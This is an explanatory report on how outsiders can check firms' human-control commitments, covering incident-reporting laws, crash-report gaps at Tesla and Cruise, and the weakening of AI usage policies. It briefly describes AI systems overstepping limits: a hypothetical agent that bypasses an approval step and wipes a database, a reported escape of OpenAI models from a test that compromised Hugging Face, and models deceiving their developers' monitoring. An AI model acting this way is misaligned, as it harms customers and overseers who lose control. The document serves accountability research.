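One well-documented failure can contradict a human-control commitment that covers every action. In July 2025 a safety monitor in a Tesla robotaxi in Austin, Texas, asked for help. A remote operator took over, sped up and drove the car over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a Tesla robotaxi into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes both crashes, using Tesla's own reports to NHTSA. Either report would contradict a claim that only software or the person on board ever drives these cars.

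An absence of incident reports proves much less. If a firm files nothing for a year, it may have had no failures, or it may have had failures that the law doesn't cover, that it didn't notice, or that someone decided not to report. The firm may also have been lucky, since an operator who approves every strike without looking causes no incident as long as the machine is right.

### Five choices in a reporting scheme

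Anyone who designs a reporting scheme has to settle:

- the trigger, which is the event that creates a duty to report;
- the deadline, and when the clock starts;
- the content, including whether the report must say what people and software each did;
- publication, and what the firm may black out;
- the penalty for a late, false or missing report.

The most important part of an incident-reporting scheme for checking human control is which events require a report. Most schemes require one when a system causes harm, because a death or a wrecked car is hard to dispute. These schemes miss cases where an agent skips a required approval but does no damage. A scheme could instead require a report whenever a system acts without a required approval, but often only the developer could notice.

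A report due within a day preserves fresh evidence but may get the facts wrong. Most deadlines start when the firm learns of the event, so a firm with poor monitoring has less to report.

### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and cover driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A firm has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For driverless cars, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, and most lesser crashes go into a monthly report. Penalties can reach $27,874 per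 violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 30-second window helps check who was in control, because drivers often grab the wheel just before impact. Tesla's public safety statistics count a crash only if its system was on within five seconds of impact, according to a June 2026 letter from two senators (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The shorter window lets a firm leave out crashes in which its software created the danger and the driver took over but failed to prevent the collision.

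The 2025 version relaxed several requirements, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains. NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five because firms had to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often took several days to begin. The longer deadline seems a small loss. A larger loss is that firms no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, a change Consumer Reports criticised in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

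NHTSA also dropped the monthly filing in which a firm with no crashes had to confirm that it had none. If a firm had hidden a crash, that confirmation could later be proved false. Without it, outsiders can't tell a firm with nothing to report from one that failed to report. NHTSA estimates that ending this and other paperwork saves 5,639 hours a year, or about 50 hours per firm.

Firms may ask to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the written narrative of what happened. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla blacks out nearly every entry in these fields in its driver-assistance reports, including 99.9 per cent of the narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. Tesla files about 85 per cent of the industry's driver-assistance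 reports, though Lambert notes that its cars probably also drive the most miles with such systems on.

Tesla used to redact its robotaxi crash narratives too. In May 2026 it released all 17, including the two about remote driving. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, so the redactions had also hidden evidence in Tesla's favour. Both remote-driving crashes happened before Markey questioned the industry, and readable narratives would already have answered part of one of his questions.

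Some Tesla reports also arrived very late. In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain more than 100 reports, many filed months after the crash (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. There may have been other problems too. Tesla did not report a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

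Several commenters asked for independent verification of the reports, but NHTSA refused. It argued in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that verification would delay reports and add to their cost, and that tools such as cryptographic ledgers were outside the scheme's scope. The agency already compares the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints. It also declined to require reports of near misses, so a wrong answer from remote staff, like the one about the Austin school bus, goes unreported if no crash follows.

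### AI incident laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

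The law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes another type of incident as a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards, but the statute's wording is narrower. The model must use deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

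Suppose an agent needs approval before deleting files, but it finds a script that bypasses the approval step and uses it to wipe a customer's database. If nobody is hurt and the damage falls short of a catastrophe, SB 53 probably requires no report. It is less clear whether the law would require a report of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The loss-of-control trigger would not apply because there were no reported injuries, but lawyers could still argue that the answer depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to elicit their behavior.

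The public may never learn how a developer answered such questions. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Legislators and the governor can see them, though possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without company names. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, usefully requires the developer to state whether an incident involved its own internal use of a model, which outsiders have almost no other way to learn.

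New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the required contents of a report as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The list does not require the developer to say who approved the action or whether anyone could have stopped it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, legislators cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

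Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Legislators postponed this duty along with the logging rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover some failures of human control, for example if a reviewer approves a hiring system's unlawful rejections without reading them, although the report would still be about the discrimination.

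| | US crash order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | Yes | No, from January 2027 | No, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Trigger | A crash with automation on in the last 30 seconds | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A serious incident involving a high-risk system |
| Usual deadline | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms |
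| Who receives the report | NHTSA, which publishes it with redactions | A state office, which will publish yearly summaries | A state office | National authorities |
| Does a bypassed approval alone trigger a report? | No | Only if it meets the narrow deception test | Probably not, since the law largely follows California's | No |

The EU deadlines come from Latham & Watkins' summary of the European Commission's draft guidance. Armed drones have no comparable public scheme, and the incident repository in the Senate's defence bill is still a proposal.

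### What Cruise told regulators

A firm can file an incident report on time and still leave out the most important fact, as Cruise, a driverless-taxi company controlled by General Motors, did in October 2023.

On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. The car stopped with her still underneath. She survived with severe injuries, and the other driver fled.

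Cruise met city, state and federal officials the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to investigate. Cruise's staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had tried to play the whole video but that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the end clearly. The written report the company sent NHTSA that day also omitted the dragging, and the clip Cruise showed journalists ended before the car moved again.

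California's Department of Motor Vehicles said its officials had seen a video that ended at the first stop. Cruise disputed this. The department learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, partly for misrepresenting safety information.

Cruise paid small fines of $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation. Losing its permits did far more damage. Its chief executive resigned, it cut about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

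Quinn Emanuel found poor judgment and hostility towards regulators at Cruise, but did not find that its leaders had intended to deceive regulators. The prosecutors' case is harder to reconcile with a simple misunderstanding. Either way, a count of reported crashes would have included this one, but a reader of the first report would have believed that the car hit the woman and stopped.

### Evidence the firm does not control

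The Cruise omission was discovered because two agencies compared what they knew. Outsiders can similarly check incident reports against police reports, ambulance and dispatch records, and local news.

Lambert matches Tesla's redacted reports to known crashes using the fields that remain visible, including the city, month, vehicle and time. He converts the time from UTC to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that the vehicle and the fatal outcome also match. A match links the report to a crash with witnesses and a police file. The reverse check starts with a crash in the news and looks for a missing report. NHTSA did this in its October 2025 letter, when it asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that had killed four people and been covered by The Independent.

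A missing report doesn't by itself prove a violation. A police file can show that a car crashed, but often not whether its automation was on. NHTSA's order addresses this by treating news stories, complaints and lawsuits as notice to the firm, even if the firm hasn't verified them. But the firm usually still holds the data that would show whether the automation was on.

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best-documented dispute over such data. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to pick up a dropped phone.

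Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The highway patrol investigator asked Tesla for crash data but did not get that file. During the lawsuit, Tesla maintained that it could not find the file. A forensic specialist working for the victims' side copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer and found traces of the file and of its upload. Tesla then located the file on its servers.

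Tesla says it made a mistake and hid nothing. One of its lawyers told the Washington Post that the company had handled the data clumsily and had not believed it had the file. The public evidence does not rule this out, and large companies do lose track of files. But the police had relied on Tesla to tell them what data existed, and Tesla's answer was wrong. Checking that answer took a lawsuit, the surviving hardware and a specialist who could read the data on it.

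In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury based its verdict on the system's design and Tesla's warnings, not on the missing file. Tesla blamed the driver, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the cruise control, and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

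Lawsuits take years and often end in settlements that keep the documents sealed. Regulators can demand data sooner, but the public may not see it. When NHTSA asked Tesla for data on eight reported crashes in March 2026, the company responded with its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026).

Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that nobody outside the company knows to ask about. In 2023 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on internal Tesla files leaked by a former employee, which included thousands of customer complaints about driver assistance. Under American law, car-industry whistleblowers can receive a share of large penalties, and in 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain AI staff and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it mainly protects employees whose job is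 to manage serious risks, so it may not protect a contractor who is told to approve an agent's actions without reading them. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give an estimate of how many incidents are on neither. The method is called *capture-recapture* because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many in the next catch are marked.

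Suppose a firm reports 40 incidents in a year. An outside source, such as police records, finds 30 incidents of the same kind, and 24 of those are also on the firm's list. The firm therefore reported 24 of the 30 incidents that someone else found, or 80 per cent. If it reported the same share of all incidents, its 40 reports are 80 per cent of the total, and the total is 50. As a formula,

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50,

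where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the overlap. The lists together contain 46 different incidents, so the estimate implies that four are on neither.

With only 30 outside incidents, the firm's true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 92 per cent, assuming those incidents were a random sample.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Severe incidents usually break this assumption because they attract both the police and the firm's lawyers. The following invented figures produce the same 40, 30 and 24.

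| | Actual incidents | Firm reported | Outside source found | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 25 | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Minor | 60 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 85 | 40 | 30 | 24 |

Here the firm reported only 47 per cent of its incidents, but the simple calculation still gives 80 per cent. An analyst can correct for this by estimating each row separately. This gives the correct totals of 25 severe incidents and (15 × 8) / 2 = 60 minor ones, although in practice an estimate based on two matches would be very rough.

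The lists are also dependent if one includes incidents taken from the other. If the firm learned of six of the 24 shared incidents from the news, it found only 18 of the outside source's 30 by itself, or 60 per cent. NHTSA's form has a field for the source of the firm's information, so an analyst can exclude such reports.

Dependence can also make a firm look worse than it is. Tesla's automatic reporting can fail when there is no mobile signal or the crash destroys the car's transmitter. If police records are especially likely to include those crashes, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too high. Failing to match two reports of the same crash has the same effect. If redactions hid four of the 24 matches, the estimated total would rise from 50 to 60 and the firm's apparent reporting rate would fall to 67 per cent. An honest firm therefore has a reason to redact less.

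For AI agents, the second list could come from customers' mail gateways or from the companies whose systems an agent damaged. If an agent bypassed an approval step without harming anyone, the incident would probably be on neither list. No formula can estimate how many incidents of a given kind occur if they never appear on either list.

### Whether penalties discourage reporting

A common objection to heavy penalties is that they discourage people from reporting incidents. The best-known alternative is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The regulator does not use the reports to punish the people who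 sent them, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports, many about events that accident investigators would not otherwise have heard of. It works partly because NASA has no power to punish anyone. But it doesn't protect people who report crimes or accidents, and aircraft operators must still notify the NTSB of an accident immediately. The reports are also voluntary, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a mistake happens.

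Aviation's experience is therefore better evidence for giving confidentiality to individuals who admit mistakes than for leniency toward companies that hide accidents. A remote agent who gave a driverless car a wrong answer, or a drone operator who approved a target without looking, knows things that are not in any log and has good reason to stay silent. A confidential channel run by a body without enforcement powers could collect those accounts. Companies could still face penalties for late, false or missing reports. The federal penalties against Cruise were for what it left out of its report, so they gave other firms little reason to hide a crash.

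California has adopted aviation's confidentiality for incident reports, but it will publish only combined, anonymised information, whereas NASA publishes individual accounts with the names removed. Individual accounts would be more useful for checking a human-control commitment because they could describe who approved an action and what that person knew. Anonymising these accounts would be harder than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one an account described. The state could delay publishing them or ask developers for permission to publish, as Tesla eventually gave for its 17 robotaxi narratives.

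## How commitments are weakened in writing

An incident can break a promise only if the promise was in force at the time. Suppose a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends, and the agent then sends one without approval. That email breaks the promise, but it would not have done so if the firm had changed its statement a month earlier to "we aim to have a person approve emails". Anyone checking a human-control commitment therefore needs to know its exact wording on the day of the incident and how the firm has changed it.

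### Five ways to weaken a sentence

A drone maker that promises "a person will approve every strike" could weaken the promise in five ways.

| Change | Weakened version | Evidence that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The sentence disappears | An archived copy or dated screenshot of the old page |
| New condition | "A person will approve every strike where the law requires it" | The amended contract or policy next to the earlier text |
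| Changed definition | The sentence stays, but "approve" now includes setting an area and a time limit in advance | Both definitions side by side, often from a separate document |
| Narrower scope | "A person will approve every strike by our Model X drones" | Lists of the products, customers and actions that each version covers |
| From "will" to "aim to" | "We aim to have a person approve every strike" | The verbs in the two versions |

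Changing a definition is the hardest way of weakening a commitment to notice, because the sentence that journalists and customers quote stays the same. Changing the wording to "aim to" makes the commitment hardest to verify, because a firm can repeatedly fall short and still truthfully say that it had the aim.

### Two deleted bans

In 2018 Google published a set of AI principles, apparently in response to a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify military targets. *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles, well, it has others* reproduces the principles' list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, surveillance that broke international norms, and technology whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Google's chief executive,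 Sundar Pichai, said at the time that the company would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue (BetaNews, *Google says it will continue to work with the military on AI*, 2018).

Google removed the list from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) could show what was missing because Bloomberg had screenshots of the old page. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

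The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) compares the 2018 and 2025 versions of Google's AI principles. Google had said it would not build technology whose purpose violated human rights principles, and now says it will use due diligence to "align with" them. This replaces a promised result with a promised effort, as adding the words "aim to" would have done. A single weapons contract could have contradicted the 2018 list, but to contradict the 2025 text, an outsider would have to show that Google's oversight was not "appropriate", a word the company can interpret for itself.

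However, Google's old list was less firm than it looked. It ruled out technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, which might not cover software that helps an army find targets but also has civilian uses. Another item, on technology likely to cause overall harm, let Google go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

OpenAI deleted a broader ban a year before Google did. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its products, prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) found that the new version still told users not to harm others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military or warfare. OpenAI had therefore narrowed the ban from everything an army does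 to weapons and direct harm. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the change could allow OpenAI to support military operations as long as its tools did not directly involve weapons.

A spokesperson first explained that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, the spokesperson added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In its changelog entry for that day, OpenAI gave only the first kind of reason, writing that it had updated the policy "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Someone who read the changelog but not the two policies would have missed the most important change.

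### How OpenAI's human-review rule changed

AI laboratories' rules on human oversight are spread across several documents, so comparing one page with its earlier version is often not enough. For example, a saved copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibits the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and lists areas such as medicine, credit, policing and national security.

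OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, strengthens the rule by replacing "decisions" with "actions", which it says include transactions and submissions. An agent that files a legal document without anyone reading it now clearly breaks the rule. Previously, its user could have argued that filing a document was not a decision.

But the new version also has a section that lets OpenAI grant "case-by-case exceptions" to chosen partners. In the 2025 copy, the changelog directly follows the list of sensitive areas, with no such section between them. The policy doesn't specify which restrictions OpenAI can waive, so the human-review rule could be one of them.

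National security customers must also follow a separate document setting out OpenAI's principles for such partnerships. In it, OpenAI promises not to support the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", then explains that this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People need only make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits on the system's use. A weapon that chose its own targets within those limits could therefore comply, even though no person would decide on each attack.

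OpenAI's principles are stricter about arrests than about attacks. OpenAI will not support software that determines by itself that a person meets the legal standard for arrest or detention. This stricter rule might also apply to a weapon attacking an identifiable person, but the document doesn't explain how the rules on arrests and attacks fit together.

In February 2026 OpenAI had listed a simpler red line for its Pentagon agreement: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract clause behind it was already conditional. The principles are undated, but they existed by 21 October, when OpenAI's changelog referred to them. They cover all national security customers, while the red line covers one contract, so they are not strictly a new version of the red line. But anyone who took the red line as OpenAI's general position would now find the principles looser.

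The principles are stricter than most human-control commitments in one respect. They require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and they recognise that reviewers may defer to the machine or lack time to assess its output. A customer whose staff approved targets without looking at them would break that rule, but OpenAI might not be able to find out.

Firms' replies to outside questions can also differ slightly from their written policies. In a reply that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions "without appropriate human review". The policy then in force did not include the word "appropriate". OpenAI may have added it carelessly, but the word would let the company decide how much review is enough.

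### Waymo's two sentences

In May 2024, Waymo wrote that its driving software "is in control of the vehicle at all times". In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, it wrote that remote agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". The later statement is weaker because it leaves room for indirect control. Waymo also disclosed in the letter an unused tool for moving a stopped car.

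These are also two separate documents, a blog post and an answer to a senator, so the difference doesn't prove that Waymo changed its promise. It may have described the same practice more carefully. Asking when Waymo built the tool could help settle this. If the tool already existed in May 2024, the blog post left something out, but if Waymo built it later, the practice changed along with the wording. Outsiders should not penalise a firm for replacing an exaggeration with a weaker but more accurate statement.

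### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's refusal

A customer can also press a developer to drop its promises. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). He also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Liang reads the order as a sign that the department would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

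According to Defense One (2026), a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher one for AI. That standard contains little about AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, and the White House has ordered a rewrite of it.

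In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction from Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Much of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

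On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

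Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The government's main argument is that officials who answer to voters should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not be able to overrule them. Joel Thayer, a lawyer quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may turn down the government's business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation.

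The argument about dependence is serious, because a unit that relies on a model can't stop to renegotiate a contract. The argument about remote interference is much weaker. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government backed away from claiming otherwise. A model could still refuse a request because of its training, as the ordinary commercial version of Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the Pentagon can test for refusals before it deploys a model, and nobody disputes that it may choose a different supplier.

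Courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views, and struck down its blacklisting under one law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel blacklisting under another law. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. It found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

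On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

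### What outsiders could verify about the refusal

There is unusually good evidence that Anthropic kept its two limits in writing. The company and the government were suing each other, yet neither disputed that the Pentagon's version of the usage policy had always contained both limits. Because they were opponents, their agreement is better evidence than a policy page. Anthropic probably means the limits, since it refused to give them up and says the resulting designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

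Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon obeyed the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or see the Pentagon's prompts. The military version of Claude does include a tool that scores prompts for risk, but the tool cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* says instead that Anthropic's classifiers could block requests and its engineers could monitor queries. The court's account is more reliable because it rests on sworn evidence that the government did not dispute. The Pentagon's inspector general could presumably read the scores and use them to look for prompts about targeting.

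The court record also suggests that the limits were less absolute than Anthropic's public statements implied. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it could call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. If so, Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions, though someone outside the military would have had to approve each one. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A compromise could have kept both limits in name while adding conditions, so outsiders would need to read the draft to know how much either side had conceded.

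Meanwhile, Anthropic had relaxed other limits for the Pentagon. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and had fewer restrictions than the commercial version. No one could have measured that difference by comparing only successive editions of the commercial policy.

### Quiet erosion and open revision

Firms sometimes have to revise their policies, and a revision is not suspicious in itself. It erodes a commitment quietly if the firm leaves readers to discover the change themselves. A firm that revises openly announces the change before it takes effect, identifies the words it is removing or relaxing, explains why, and keeps the old version available.

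| Change | Notice | Did the firm identify what it had relaxed? | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's military ban, January 2024 | A changelog entry | No | Clarity, and later national security work |
| Google's weapons pledge, February 2025 | A blog post the same day | No | Democracies should lead in AI |
| OpenAI's usage policy, autumn 2026 | 30 days, with a link to the previous version | Partly. The changelog mentions new approval requirements but not the exceptions | Clarification |

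Google published a blog post about its new principles and referred reporters to it, but the post did not mention the promises Google had dropped, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). Someone who read only the post would not have learned that Google had changed its position.

Outsiders can test the reasons a firm gives for weakening a commitment. If it cites competition, they can check whether the change goes further than competition required. OpenAI's cybersecurity work with DARPA might have justified an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but it doesn't explain why the company removed the words "military and warfare". Outsiders can also ask whether the firm would restore the promise if its rivals made the same one. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If that is true, a promise by one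 firm mainly moves the work to another, and only a rule that binds all of them would protect human control.

If a firm blames a change in the law, it should be able to name the law and its date, and show that keeping the promise would now be illegal. The "any lawful use" order would fail this test, because Hegseth set terms for what the Pentagon buys. A firm that drops its limits to keep the contract has made a commercial decision, which may be reasonable but was not required by law.

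A firm that weakens a promise because technology has improved should first have measured the improvement on the same kind of work, with and without a person. Anthropic partly met this standard when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It published the share of dangerous commands that people and its classifier each caught, but it had designed the comparison itself. The same test should apply to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. The company says that AI is not yet reliable enough, which implies that it might one day drop the limit. If it published now what level of reliability would be enough and who would measure it, outsiders could later tell whether it dropped the limit for technical or commercial reasons.

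OpenAI attributes its national security principles to changes in "AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment". It doesn't link any of these changes to a particular rule, so outsiders can't test whether the changes justify the rules.

### A procedure for comparing versions

A journalist, a campaign group or a customer can track a firm's wording with little money and no access to the firm.

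1. **Save every version.** This includes usage policies, safety frameworks, product pages, letters to legislators and published contract terms. For Anduril it would include the marketing page that promises an "operator on the loop". Record the date and a hash of each file, and put a copy in a public archive, since a firm can dispute a copy that only its critic holds. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks companies' policies, stores the capture time and a hash for each version.
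2. **Compare on a schedule.** Once a month is probably enough, with extra checks after a new contract, law or product. Software can highlight the differences, but a person has to read them. ConductAtlas once logged a change to an acceptable use policy even though the text before and after was identical.
3. **Sort the differences.** Put the old and new sentences about people's role next to each other. For each, note who must act, what they must do, which actions it covers, and how the firm defines its terms. Then label every difference as one of the five kinds of weakening, as a strengthening, or as neither.
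4. **List the exceptions.** Note who can grant them, to which customers, and whether the firm reports how many it has granted.
5. **Ask the firm what practice changed.** "Why did you change the policy?" invites a press release. It is better to ask what a customer could do on 20 November that it could not do the day before, and whether any customer has done it. Save the answer, and compare its wording with the policy too.

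An outsider using the procedure would have caught all the changes to OpenAI's human-review rule, but only if they followed the link from the usage policy to the national security principles. Promises that depend on someone else's rules, as OpenAI's weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy, also need to be checked whenever those rules change.

Comparing documents can't detect a decline in practice if the wording hasn't changed, for example when reviewers gradually stop looking at what they approve. It also fails when the important terms are in a secret contract. OpenAI may attach written terms to an exception for one partner, and its policy doesn't commit it to publishing them. The public can read about Anthropic's separate policy for the Pentagon because the two sides went to court and a court order describes it.

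Since 8 July 2026, the deadline in Hegseth's order, the safest assumption is that a supplier's public usage policy doesn't limit the Pentagon unless the supplier publishes a contract term showing that it does. This will sometimes be wrong, because officials may have missed the deadline or agreed to extra limits. A supplier could correct the assumption without revealing its contracts by stating whether any customer's terms on human control are weaker than its public policy, and letting an auditor who has read the contracts confirm the answer.
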